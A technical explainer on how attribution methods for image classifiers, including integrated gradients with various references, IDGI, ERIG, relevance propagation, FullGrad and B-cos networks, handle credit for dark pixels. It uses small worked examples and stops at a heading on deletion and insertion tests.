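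The theoretical argument concerns piecewise linear scores. In the paper's example, the score is x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a zero reference, integrated gradients credits x₁ and x₂ with 2.5 and 3.5 at the point (1.5, 1.5), but with 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Both points lie where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, yet x₂ gets more credit at the first because the path from zero also passes through the region where x₂ has the larger weight. A reference in the same region as the input avoids this, and the paper gives the resulting credit as 3 to 1.

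That ratio holds only if both inputs are equally far from the reference. With a reference of (1.4, 1.2), which is also in the right region, the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for x₁ and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for x₂, equal even though the weights are 3 to 1. A local reference keeps gradients from other regions out of the average, but each attribution is still multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The blind value for a linear score is now the average pixel value within the neighbourhood, which could work against a black object. If a killer whale's neighbourhood consisted of other killer whales in similar positions, the references would be dark in the same places and the black skin would lose attribution. The effect is probably weak with nine neighbourhoods for 1,000 classes, because each covers about 110 classes on average. More, smaller neighbourhoods would strengthen it.

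### The image that leaves the network most uncertain

The references so far look uninformative to people or are typical of the data. Tan argues that a reference should be uninformative to the network, and gives a classifier that separates black images from white ones as a case where black clearly isn't. His maximum entropy baseline is the image for which the network's probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes:

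x′ = the image that maximises H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities p of all the classes. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every class is equally likely. A program finds the image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of a starting image to raise H. This takes little computation because the program does it once for each network and uses the result for all photographs.

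Tan first tested a simplified version, with the same value at every position, on small artificial datasets where he knew which columns determined the label. The attributions were most accurate when the reference value was near the point of highest entropy. MNIST has no such ground truth, so he compared the maps with a consensus of several existing explanation methods, using 100 digits per network. For two networks, the best reference value almost coincided with the point of highest entropy. For two others, chosen because that point lay far from zero, the best value shifted in the same direction but matched less closely. The consensus is a weak standard, because if the methods share a preference for bright pixels, the consensus will have it too.

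A uniform reference of this kind still has a blind value, its own colour. If the reference's pixels may differ, the blind value varies from place to place, and there may be more than one such reference. Suppose the four-pixel score competes with one other class whose raw score is always 2. The entropy is highest when the four-pixel score is also 2. Mid-grey meets this condition and gives the map (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). So do (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 1, −1, −1), and the image (0, 0, 1, 1) itself, which gives zero everywhere. All three references have the same maximum entropy, so the map depends on where the search started.

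### The nearest image on the decision boundary

In their 2025 guidelines for networks with two classes, Morasso and colleagues recommend that the reference lie on the decision boundary, resemble the training data, and be the closest such image to the input. A path from a more distant boundary point may cross the boundary again, which mixes in gradients from other parts of the boundary.

Their search starts from an image and checks which class the network predicts. It then moves the image a step towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, with larger steps when the network is more confident, and repeats this until the probability reaches 0.5. The user runs the search many times and keeps the boundary point nearest to the input.

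For a linear score, this reference removes the brightness factor altogether. The shortest way to the boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If the score at the boundary is b, the attribution of pixel i is

(S(x) − b) × wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

which does not contain the pixel's value. Suppose the four-pixel classifier has its boundary at 1.6, and the image is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6), which scores 2. The nearest boundary image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7), and every pixel gets 0.1.

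This is more complicated for (0, 0, 1, 1) because white pixels cannot become brighter. The nearest valid image is therefore (0.2, 0.2, 1, 1), and the attributions are (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). These zeros are easier to defend than those from a black reference because, in a detector of darkness, a white pixel is already as unfavourable to the class as it can be, so there is no evidence to remove.

This is much less certain to work for photographs. The nearest boundary image for a deep network may differ from the original by an imperceptible pattern, like the altered microscope image that Sundararajan and colleagues rejected as a reference. The requirement to resemble the training data is meant to exclude such images, but Morasso and colleagues tested their search only on artificial data. Their largest test used simulated brain images of 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information about the class.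 The attributions in that test were all positive, as they had predicted, but that follows largely from choosing the nearest point and doesn't show that each pixel got the right amount.

### An edited copy of the photograph

One way to compare a medical scan with a healthy one is to use an edited copy of the same scan as the reference. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a method called MedXGAN that produces such a reference. It trains an image generator together with the classifier and uses the generator to edit the scan until the classifier's score is close to 0. The generator represents each image as a list of numbers, and intermediate steps between the two lists give a series of realistic images xᵏ, where a straight path would give double exposures. The attribution is

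LIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over k of ∂S(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ

With a generated reference, the blind pixels are those that the generator leaves unchanged. If it replaces a dark lesion with lighter healthy skin, the lesion can get credit for being dark, and the unaltered skin around it gets none. The map can then show the effect of the lesion's darkness, which a black reference misses, as long as the edit removes what the classifier responded to and nothing else.

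The formula does not satisfy completeness exactly, because a single distance can be factored out of the average only on a straight path. The generator's path is curved in pixel space, so an exact total would require multiplying each gradient by the pixel's change at that step. The formula assigns zero to a pixel that lightens halfway along the path and then returns to its original value, although these changes may have affected the score. The method also requires a generator good enough for the kind of image in question, and training that generator requires full access to the classifier.

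## Sharing credit by gradient size or by weights

A method can also keep the total credit correct but divide it without regard to how far each pixel is from its reference value. Some rules divide it by the size of the gradient, others use the network's weights, and one also gives credit to the bias terms. Under most of them, a black pixel can get credit even when the reference image is black. However, several give the same credit to a pixel whose colour supports the class and to one whose colour counts against it.

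### One step along the path

Integrated gradients goes from the reference image to the photograph in many small steps. Suppose that one step changes pixel i by Δxᵢ and the class score by d. If gᵢ is the gradient entry for that pixel at the start of the step, the pixel's credit for the step is

creditᵢ = shareᵢ × d, where shareᵢ = gᵢΔxᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼΔxⱼ

The shares add up to 1, though a single share can be negative or greater than 1. When the step is small, the sum in the denominator is nearly equal to d, so the credit is approximately gᵢΔxᵢ, as before.

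In the four-pixel example with a black reference and ten equal steps, each white pixel rises by 0.1 per step and the score falls by 0.2. Each white pixel gets half of that fall. The black pixels do not change, so they get none of it at any step.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses the same framework to compare methods, but it describes the shares in integrated gradients as roughly proportional to the gradient alone. This leaves out Δxᵢ, which makes a black pixel's share zero. A rule that used only the gradient could give the same pixel a large share.

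### The complaint about noise

Researchers first looked for other rules because the maps were speckled, not because they missed dark objects. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traced some of the speckle to the straight path. For one photograph, it plotted how fast the score changed along the path from black and how large the gradient was at each point. The score hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, yet the gradient stayed large.

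On flat stretches of a path, where the model's output barely changes, the large positive and negative credits of different pixels cancel in the total but still count in each pixel's attribution. Each pixel's credits could average out over the whole path, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points tend to be correlated, so irrelevant pixels can end up with credit.

Their remedy is a different path. At each step, the program moves only some of the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, namely the 10% with the smallest gradients. Each pixel's credit is still its gradient times its movement. Pixels only move towards their final values, so with a black reference, a black pixel never moves and still gets no credit. The four-pixel example still gives (0, 0, −1, −1).

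### IDGI: sharing by squared gradient

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, blamed the way each step divides the credit instead of the path. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, can use any path, including the straight one. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient g at the current image.
2. It measures the change in score, d, between the current image and the next one on the path.
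3. It gives pixel i the credit d × gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².
4. It moves to the next image and adds up each pixel's credits.

The squares come from a geometric argument. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest. If we move from the current image straight along that direction until the score equals that of the next image on the path, pixel i changes by approximately d × gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ². Multiplying this change by the gradient gᵢ gives the credit in step 3. IDGI still multiplies a gradient by a movement, but it computes the movement from the network's gradient and does not use the photograph's brightness.

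Yang and colleagues split each step along the path into two parts. The first follows the gradient, which they call the important direction. The second, which they call the noise direction, leads from the end of the first part to the next image on the path. The score is the same at both ends of the second part, so they argue that credit assigned along it explains nothing and should be left out.

The argument proves that the omitted credits add up to zero, but not that each one is meaningless. The four-pixel example, again with image (0, 0, 1, 1) and a score of 2, shows what they can contain.

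| Reference | Change in score | Integrated gradients | IDGI | Part that IDGI leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −2 | (0, 0, −1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| White | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Mid-grey | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |

The black pixels now get as much credit as the white ones, which is correct because the classifier is equally sensitive to all four. But the sign of the credit depends only on whether the score rose or fell along the path. The classifier recognises this class by darkness, yet a black reference makes the black pixels appear to count against the class, and a white reference makes the white pixels appear to count in favour of it. With a mid-grey reference, the score stays at 2 along the whole path, so the map is blank.

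The part that IDGI leaves out is the same for all three references, and it is the only part that distinguishes dark pixels from bright ones. It also has the right signs, positive for the black pixels and negative for the white ones. The supposed noise in this example is therefore information about brightness. In a real network it may be a mixture of such information and speckle, and the geometric argument gives no way to separate them.

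### Credit for pixels that never moved

For any linear score, IDGI gives pixel i

(S(x) − S(x′)) × wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. This is the formula that the nearest image on the decision boundary produced, with the reference's score in place of the boundary's. Neither the pixel's value nor its reference value appears in it, so no colour is a blind value.

This also means that a pixel can get credit for a change in the score even if its own value did not change. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 1, 1), which differs from the image (0, 0, 1, 1) only in the first pixel. The score rises from 1 to 2 as that pixel turns black. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0, 0, 0), while IDGI gives 0.25 to every pixel, including the three that are the same in both images.

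That is a serious drawback when the reference is a well-chosen comparison. If a photograph contains a black square and the reference is the same photograph without the square, integrated gradients assigns credit only inside the square, while IDGI spreads it over every part of the photograph where the gradient isn't zero. IDGI is therefore unsuitable for explaining why two particular images got different scores.

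The rule is more attractive when pixels affect the score jointly. For the score (1 − x₁) × x₂ and the image (0, 1), integrated gradients with a black reference credits only the right pixel. IDGI gives the left pixel 1 − π/4, or about 0.21, and the right pixel about 0.79. A white reference swaps the two amounts, so the reference still affects the division, but both pixels get some credit in either case.

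### Properties that IDGI gains and loses

IDGI satisfies completeness exactly with any number of steps, even one, because the shares at each step add up to 1 and the changes in score add up to the full difference. Users therefore can't tell from a wrong total that there were too few steps, as they can with integrated gradients. In the last example, a single step from black uses only the gradient at the black image, which is (0, 1). The result is (0, 1) instead of (0.21, 0.79), but both add up to 1.

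Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found that the number of steps matters more for IDGI than for the methods it modifies. They point out that the imagined move along the gradient only approximately reaches the right score, because it treats the network as linear over that distance. Shorter steps reduce the error. Their experiments with 8 to 128 steps agreed with this analysis.

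They also noticed that IDGI's example maps showed patches and no longer traced the edges of the photograph. One would expect this, because IDGI removes the pixel's displacement, which can introduce the photograph's outlines into a map.

IDGI loses linearity, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Take two scores, f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂, with a black reference and the image (1, 1). IDGI gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, so linearity requires (1, 2) for the combined score f₁ + 2f₂. Integrated gradients gives (1, 2), but IDGI gives (0.6, 2.4) because it shares credit in proportion to the squared gradient, so a pixel with twice the gradient gets four times the credit.

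Yang and colleagues reply that people usually want to explain one complex network, not a weighted sum of several. That is reasonable, but a network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum, and with IDGI a user can no longer explain the parts separately and add up the maps. Bilodeau and colleagues' result about random guessing concerns only methods that are both complete and linear, so it does not cover IDGI, though this doesn't show that IDGI would do better.

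IDGI is also more sensitive than the plain gradient to how each colour channel is scaled. In the earlier example, where normalisation turns equal gradients for red and blue into 0.2 and 0.4, IDGI gives red 20% of the credit and blue 80%. Integrated gradients avoids this problem.

### ERIG: a softer division

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, or ERIG, starts from a different complaint. An imperceptible change to a photograph can alter its attribution map drastically while the network's prediction stays the same. The ERIG paper attributes this to erratic gradients, which integrated gradients and IDGI both pass directly into the shares. It puts a softmax in between:

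shareᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

A low value of τ, called the temperature, concentrates the credit on the few pixels with the largest gradients, and a high value spreads it almost evenly. The formula makes the shares as even as possible while keeping the average squared gradient, weighted by the shares, above a chosen minimum. It uses squared gradients because a small random disturbance to pixel i gives the score a variance proportional to gᵢ².

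The paper proves a limit on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. One part of the limit comes from the network's own response and does not depend on τ. The other comes from changes in the shares, and it halves when τ doubles. Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a map, because one that gave every pixel the same share would have perfectly stable shares but contain no information about which pixels mattered. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and recommends τ = 3 as a compromise.

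The four pixels in the example have equal gradients, so each gets a quarter of the credit at any temperature. ERIG therefore gives each pixel the same attribution as IDGI: −0.5 from a black baseline, 0.5 from a white one and 0 from a mid-grey one.

IDGI and ERIG give different results if the image has a fifth pixel that the classifier ignores. Its gradient is 0, so IDGI gives it no credit. ERIG still gives it a positive share, because exp(0) is 1. With τ = 3 and a white reference, the four relevant pixels get about 0.42 each and the ignored one gets 0.30. ERIG therefore no longer forces black pixels to zero, but a pixel's credit is no longer evidence that the classifier used it, and only the differences in credit between pixels are informative.

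A lower temperature reduces the credit for ignored pixels but makes the map more erratic. At τ = 0.1, the ignored pixel gets about 1/22,000 of the credit each relevant pixel gets, but a pixel with a gradient of 1.2 gets about 81 times as much as one with a gradient of 1.

The right temperature τ also depends on the pixel scale. Changing from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale makes every squared gradient 65,025 times smaller. Unless the user divides τ by the same number, the shares become almost equal. IDGI's shares stay the same because the common factor cancels out.

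The ERIG paper notes that the sign of a gradient is useful for some purposes, such as explaining concepts absent from an image, and tests a variant that multiplies each share by that sign. For the four-pixel classifier, this gives 0.5 everywhere from a black baseline and −0.5 everywhere from a white one. The variant reverses the signs but still treats black and white pixels alike, and its shares no longer add up to the change in score. A rule would need to use a pixel's colour as well as its gradient to distinguish black pixels from white ones.

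Yang and colleagues designed IDGI to remove noise, and the case for ERIG is based on stability. Neither method was designed to deal with brightness. Both sets of experiments used a black reference, and the published gains in benchmark scores are averages that could come from cleaner maps of bright objects. The formulas imply that both methods give credit to dark pixels, but this would need a separate test.

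### Relevance propagation at the input layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back from layer to layer, and the amount that reaches a unit is called its relevance. For the four-pixel classifier, the basic rule of weight times value gives the pixels (0, 0, −1, −1) and leaves the remaining 4 at the constant.

Grégoire Montavon and colleagues derived other rules in 2017 in a paper on deep Taylor decomposition. Among them are separate rules for the input layer. For a unit that outputs the positive part of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the derivation looks for a nearby input x̃ at which the output just reaches zero. This is called a root point. The contribution of pixel i to the unit's output is then

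wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and the unit divides its relevance in the same proportions. This is again a weight times a distance from a reference, but every unit has its own reference. The choice of root point determines the rule.

**The squared-weight rule.** If pixels may take any value, the nearest root point lies straight along the weights, and each pixel's share of the unit's relevance is

wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

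For a single linear unit, IDGI uses these shares. The four pixels get 0.5 each, so the black ones are no longer at zero, but the white ones get the same positive credit. The root point is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the white pixels get credit for being darker than 1.5, a value brighter than white that no real image can contain.

**The bounded-pixel rule.** The second rule keeps the root point within the range of allowed values. Let l be the encoded value of black and h that of white. The share of pixel i is proportional to

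(xᵢ − l) × wᵢ if the weight is positive, and (xᵢ − h) × wᵢ if it is negative

A pixel is therefore compared with black if its weight is positive and with white if its weight is negative. In the four-pixel example, all weights are −1 and h is 1. Each black pixel gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 and each white pixel gets 0, so the attributions are (1, 1, 0, 0).

This matches the map from integrated gradients with a white reference, but doesn't require knowing in advance that white is the right choice. The bounded-pixel rule also works for a unit that detects contrast. For the score (x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ + x₂), a white reference would credit only the dark half of the image, and a black one only the bright half. The bounded-pixel rule gives all four pixels 0.5, which is consistent with the classifier depending on them equally.

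A unit still gives zero to black pixels with a positive weight and white pixels with a negative weight. As with the nearest boundary image, these zeros are defensible, because such a pixel already has the colour that does least to activate the unit. The user has to supply the correct limits, which are the values of black and white after any normalisation.

### Does the assumption about bias terms hold?

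The derivation assumes that bias terms are zero or negative and that the encoded value 0 lies within the allowed range. An image of zeros then makes a unit's output zero, which guarantees a root point. The four-pixel classifier violates the bias assumption on the usual scale because its constant is 4, so an image of zeros scores 4.

Units that detect darkness typically violate the assumption. When black is encoded as 0, a first-layer unit needs a positive bias to be active over solid black, so the assumption rules out every such unit. Units that respond to contrast can still satisfy it.

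In the four-pixel example, the rule works anyway because the allowed range contains a root point, the all-white image, which scores 0. If the scale changes so that black is −1 and white is 0, the constant becomes 0, the assumption holds, and the bounded-pixel rule again gives (1, 1, 0, 0).

If the constant on the original scale is 5 instead, the image scores 3 and even an all-white image scores 1, so no allowed image is a root point. The formula still gives (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), but turning a black pixel white lowers the score by only 1. The extra 0.5 for each black pixel comes from a part of the constant that no change of colour could remove. Ordinary training does not prevent such bias terms, so a user who applies the rule to an existing network cannot assume that all the relevance assigned to the pixels is evidence from them.

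### The same score from different units

Relevance propagation also depends on how a network computes its score. Consider again the grey-feather detector, whose score is 1 − |2x − 1| for a pixel value x between 0 and 1. Two ReLU networks that compute this score are

A: 1 − relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x)

B: relu(2x) − 2 × relu(2x − 1)

Networks A and B give the same score for every allowed pixel value. At mid-grey, where the score is 1, both units in network A output 0. If the output unit follows the basic rule, it passes them no relevance, so all of the score stays with the constant and the grey pixel gets 0. In network B, the first unit outputs 1 and passes all its relevance to the pixel, which gets 1.

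Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same scores for every input should also have the same attributions, and they object to methods that lack this property, which they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients and IDGI have it on a given path because they use only scores and gradients. With relevance propagation, a better rule at the input layer can help a dark or grey pixel only if the layers above pass relevance down to it.

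### FullGrad: crediting the bias terms

Relevance assigned to a constant does not appear in the pixel map. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this is unavoidable for a method with only one number per pixel. A linear score of four pixels is defined by five numbers: the four weights and the constant. The scores 4 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and 5 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) have the same gradient map, although the second score is 1 higher for every image.

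They generalise this to piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU units. No map can both account for the score and depend only on the weights and constant of the linear piece that contains the image. Integrated gradients accounts for the score, so its map can change even when the image stays within one piece. The plain gradient is constant within a piece but does not account for the score.

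FullGrad solves this by also giving credit to the bias terms, using the identity that splits the score into gradient times input and bias times gradient. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so the filter's bias term also appears at every position. Multiplying the bias by the gradient at each position gives a grid of numbers. FullGrad enlarges these grids to the size of the photograph and adds them to the map of gradient times input.

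Adding the bias terms to gradient times input can restore the missing evidence from dark pixels without a reference image. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 1), a convolutional layer computes 1 − xᵢ at each of the four positions, and the class score is the sum. Gradient times input is (0, 0, −1, −1), and the bias terms contribute (1, 1, 1, 1). Together they give (1, 1, 0, 0), which credits the black pixels and adds up to the score of 2.

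For their published map, however, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute value of each map and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 before adding, instead of adding the signed numbers. Comparing the same classifier on three pixel scales shows that taking absolute values alone undoes the correction.

| Scale, black to white | Gradient times input | Bias contribution at each position | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
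|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0, −1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| −1 to 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

The signed sum does not depend on the scale, because a shift changes the product and the bias contribution by equal and opposite amounts. With absolute values, the same classifier appears to rely mostly on white pixels, equally on all pixels, or only on black ones, depending on the scale. On the usual scale, every pixel of an all-white image would get 2, even though the image's score is 0. The rescaling can distort the result further if it subtracts the lowest value in each map, because this removes a uniform bias map such as (1, 1, 1, 1).

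Srinivas and Fleuret chose absolute values deliberately, and report that they worked well on tests that only require locating the important regions. A version without absolute values did much better on a task where the sign matters, removing pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. They advise users to choose the processing that suits the application. For someone who suspects that a classifier relies on dark regions, that means keeping the signs.

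Even the signed version depends on where the network stores its constants. If a single unit connected to all four pixels computed the same score, the constant of 4 would have no position in the image. FullGrad's published map leaves out the bias terms of such fully connected layers, so the black pixels would again receive no credit. In deeper convolutional layers, each position corresponds to a whole patch of the photograph, so a bias contribution there can show that a dark region matters, but not which of its pixels do.

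## Giving dark pixels their own input channels

The remedies so far change the explanation and leave the classifier as it is. It is also possible to change what the classifier receives. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, added a negative of the photograph as three extra channels, so that each pixel enters the network as six numbers:

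[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

When each pixel is encoded as (r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b), black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). CoDA-Nets needed this encoding because training can make the networks themselves rely on bright pixels.

### Why some networks learn to favour bright pixels

Each unit in a CoDA-Net computes new weights for every input. It multiplies the input x by learned matrices, shrinks the result to a weight vector w(x) of Euclidean length at most 1, and outputs the weighted sum w(x)·x. When these layers are stacked, the final class score is also a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that depend on the image. The map shows the terms of that sum, wᵢ(x) × xᵢ, so it resembles gradient times input.

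Because a unit's weights have length 1, its output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, which pushes the weights to resemble typical patterns of that class and makes the maps easier to read. But with three colour channels, a white pixel has length √3, about 1.73, and a black pixel has length 0. Böhle and colleagues argue that training therefore favours pixels with large colour values.

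The same limit applies to a simpler unit that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed as a replacement for the ordinary weighted sum:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵ·x × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1 the unit is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, the usual choice, an input at 60 degrees to the weights gives a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. The units have no bias terms, so the pixel contributions add up to the class score, apart from a fixed constant added at the end.

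With three colour channels, an all-black image is a list of zeros. In a network without bias terms, every layer then outputs zeros and every class scores 0, whatever the network has learned. Such a network could not implement the four-pixel classifier, which gives an all-black image its highest score. Halving a photograph's brightness would halve the score of every class. Black pixels also can't contribute to the negative scores that training gives wrong classes.

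### Is the map wrong?

If a network has learned to rely on bright pixels, a map that gives dark ones little credit may be accurate. For example, a whale classifier might recognise the animal by its white patches and the water around it. Changing the map would then hide a real property of the network.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more kinds of network and describes a related case. Some networks had learned to take a large positive contribution to every class from the edges of the image, then use the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The edges substituted for the missing bias terms. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, but this made them harder to interpret. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets instead of the maps, and the new networks' maps concentrated on the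 objects.

A three-channel map can still miss a black pixel that matters, because black pixels affect the angle between the input and the weights. Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 has weights (0, 1) and takes two grey-scale pixels as input, the first black and the second white. The input is then (0, 1), the output is 1 and the contributions are (0, 1). If the black pixel turns white, the weighted sum is still 1, but the cosine falls to 0.71 and so does the output. The original output therefore depends on the first pixel being black, even though the map shows a contribution of 0 for that pixel.

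### What the extra channels do

In the four-pixel example, the new encoding gives each grey-scale pixel two numbers, x and 1 − x. The classifier can put a weight of 0 on the first and 1 on the second:

f(x) = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄)

This is the same score as before, but without a separate constant. For the image (0, 0, 1, 1), the contributions are (1, 1, 0, 0). They add up to the full score of 2, and the credit goes to the black pixels.

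The two-pixel unit also improves. The black and white pair is now encoded as (0, 1, 1, 0), and a unit whose weights point in that direction outputs 1.41, half from each pixel. If the black pixel turns white, the output falls to 0.35.

Every colour has at least one nonzero channel in this encoding, so methods that measure from zero can attribute importance to a pixel of any colour. Six zeros represent a missing pixel, much as a list of zeros represents a missing word in text networks. The encoding helps only methods that measure from zero. Integrated gradients with a black photograph as the reference would still assign zero importance to a black pixel, because the pixel and its reference would both be (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

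The extra channels also make it possible to draw the explanation in colour. B-cos weights learn to match an input's direction, and with three channels a nearly black pixel, (0.001, 0, 0), has the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0). With six channels the two are about 48 degrees apart, so the direction of the weights identifies a colour. Böhle and colleagues draw each pixel that contributes positively in the colour of its weights, and make pixels with larger weights more opaque. An important black region can appear as solid black on a light background, but an important white region would be hard to see.

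The contributions are still ambiguous, because x + (1 − x) is always 1, so any pixel can supply a constant whatever its colour. The four-pixel classifier could use weights of 1 and 2 for the first pixel and −1 and 0 for the third, and leave the other two pixels' weights unchanged. Every image would get the same score, but the contributions for (0, 0, 1, 1) would be (2, 1, −1, 0). The limit on the length of the weights discourages this, because the new weights are longer and so produce lower scores once scaled to length 1. Still, training can find such solutions, as it did in the networks that used image edges as a constant.

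### Equal sums but unequal lengths

The six channels add up to 3 for every colour, from which Böhle and colleagues conclude that dark and bright pixels now have the same amount of signal. But a unit's output is limited by the length of its input vector, which still varies with colour.

| Colour | Length with three channels | Length with six channels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.73 |
| Dark grey (0.25) | 0.43 | 1.37 |
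| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| White | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Pure red | 1 | 1.73 |

Black and white pixels now have the same length, which removes the preference for bright pixels over dark ones. Mid-grey pixels are the shortest, at √1.5, about 71% of the length of black or white. A solid mid-grey patch can therefore produce at most 71% of the output of a solid black or white patch. The gap is wider within a mixed patch, where a mid-grey pixel contributes half as much as a black or white one if the unit's weights match the patch perfectly, because each pixel's contribution is then proportional to its squared length.

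Grey is also harder to detect. With B = 2, a unit whose weights match black outputs 1.73 for a black pixel and 0.61 for a mid-grey one, a difference of 1.12. A unit whose weights match mid-grey outputs 1.22 for mid-grey and 0.87 for black or white, a difference of only 0.36. With B = 1, the grey unit would output 1.22 for every colour, because the six channels always add up to the same total.

How much this matters in a trained network is uncertain. The limit applies to a whole patch at once, and the feathers of a great grey owl have dark and light markings that a unit can match. The 2023 networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers, so the length of the input limits the final score less directly. The remaining disadvantage for grey is much milder than the original one for black, since a grey pixel can always contribute something.

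Dividing each pixel's six numbers by the length of the vector they form would make all the vectors the same length and preserve the colour, since a vector's direction identifies its colour. However, the six numbers would no longer have the same sum for every pixel, adding up to about 1.73 for black or white and 2.45 for mid-grey.

### Evidence for the encoding

The published tests of these networks provide little evidence about dark pixels. The main test arranges nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive credit for each class falls on the right photograph. Credit spread at random would score 11%. In the 2023 experiments, the B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

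These are large differences, but B-cos networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways besides the encoding. The test also doesn't measure whether a map leaves out dark regions. A map that highlighted only the whale's white patch would get a perfect score, because all of its attribution would fall on the correct photograph.

A direct test would train the same network once with three channels and once with six, then compare how much each relies on dark objects. *B-cos Networks* reports no such comparison. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, changed five other components of a ResNet-18 one at a time but kept the six channels. Their results suggest the high grid scores come mainly from components other than the six channels. The network scored 33.8% with B = 1 and 87.4% with B = 2. When the normalisation layers were allowed to subtract an average again, the score fell from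 86.8% to 28.8%, while classification accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

The case for six channels therefore rests on the mathematics. It is strong for black pixels in a network without bias terms, because their values are all zero and can't contribute to any weighted sum. Only experiments can show how strongly training would favour bright pixels over moderately dark ones, and the grid test does not show this.

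### The cost of changing the network

The extra channels add little to a network's size, since they only double the number of weights in the first layer. The specialised networks are slower, however. CoDA-Nets took so much longer to train that in 2021 Böhle and colleagues had results for only 100 of ImageNet's classes. The 2022 B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size. Three of the B-cos designs were 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, and a fourth was 0.6 points more accurate.

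Even if the method were faster, a hospital that wants to explain its current classifier would get an explanation of a new one, which may rely on different features. The rules that share credit by gradient size or by weights can work on the existing network.

Arya and colleagues reduced the training needed by converting already trained networks into B-cos networks and then training them further. On average, the converted networks reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Five of the twelve converted networks became more accurate than the originals, but the accuracy of an extensively trained ResNet-50 fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

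The first step of the conversion leaves the network's scores unchanged. Ordinary networks usually receive normalised values. If s′ is a channel's normalised value, normalising the negative channel in the same way gives −s′. If the original first layer has a weight w for a channel, the new layer uses w/2 for s′ and −w/2 for −s′:

(w/2) × s′ + (−w/2) × (−s′) = w × s′

Further training then adapts the network to B = 2 and to the removal of its bias terms.

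This version of the encoding no longer guarantees every colour a nonzero input. Arya and colleagues say they use six channels so that explanations can appear in colour, and they keep the normalisation so that the trained network receives the kind of values it was trained on. After normalisation the six numbers add up to 0 instead of 3, and a pixel of the average colour becomes six zeros. That pixel can't contribute to any class score, however long the training continues.

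On the normalised scale from the earlier example, black is −1.8, mid-grey 0.2 and white 2.2. With the same weights, the whale's black skin can receive nearly as much credit as its white patch, but a mid-grey feather gets about a tenth as much as white. Black objects could also have received this credit with the original three normalised channels, because black was already far from zero. Grey objects benefit from the negative channels only if the network receives values from 0 to 1 without normalisation, as the B-cos networks trained from scratch do.

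## Testing whether a dark pixel mattered

Researchers usually test a saliency map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and recording how the class score changes. They don't need to know in advance what the map should look like. But every pixel in an image must have a value, so removing a pixel means giving it another colour. If that colour is black, removing a black pixel leaves the image unchanged.

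### Deletion and insertion

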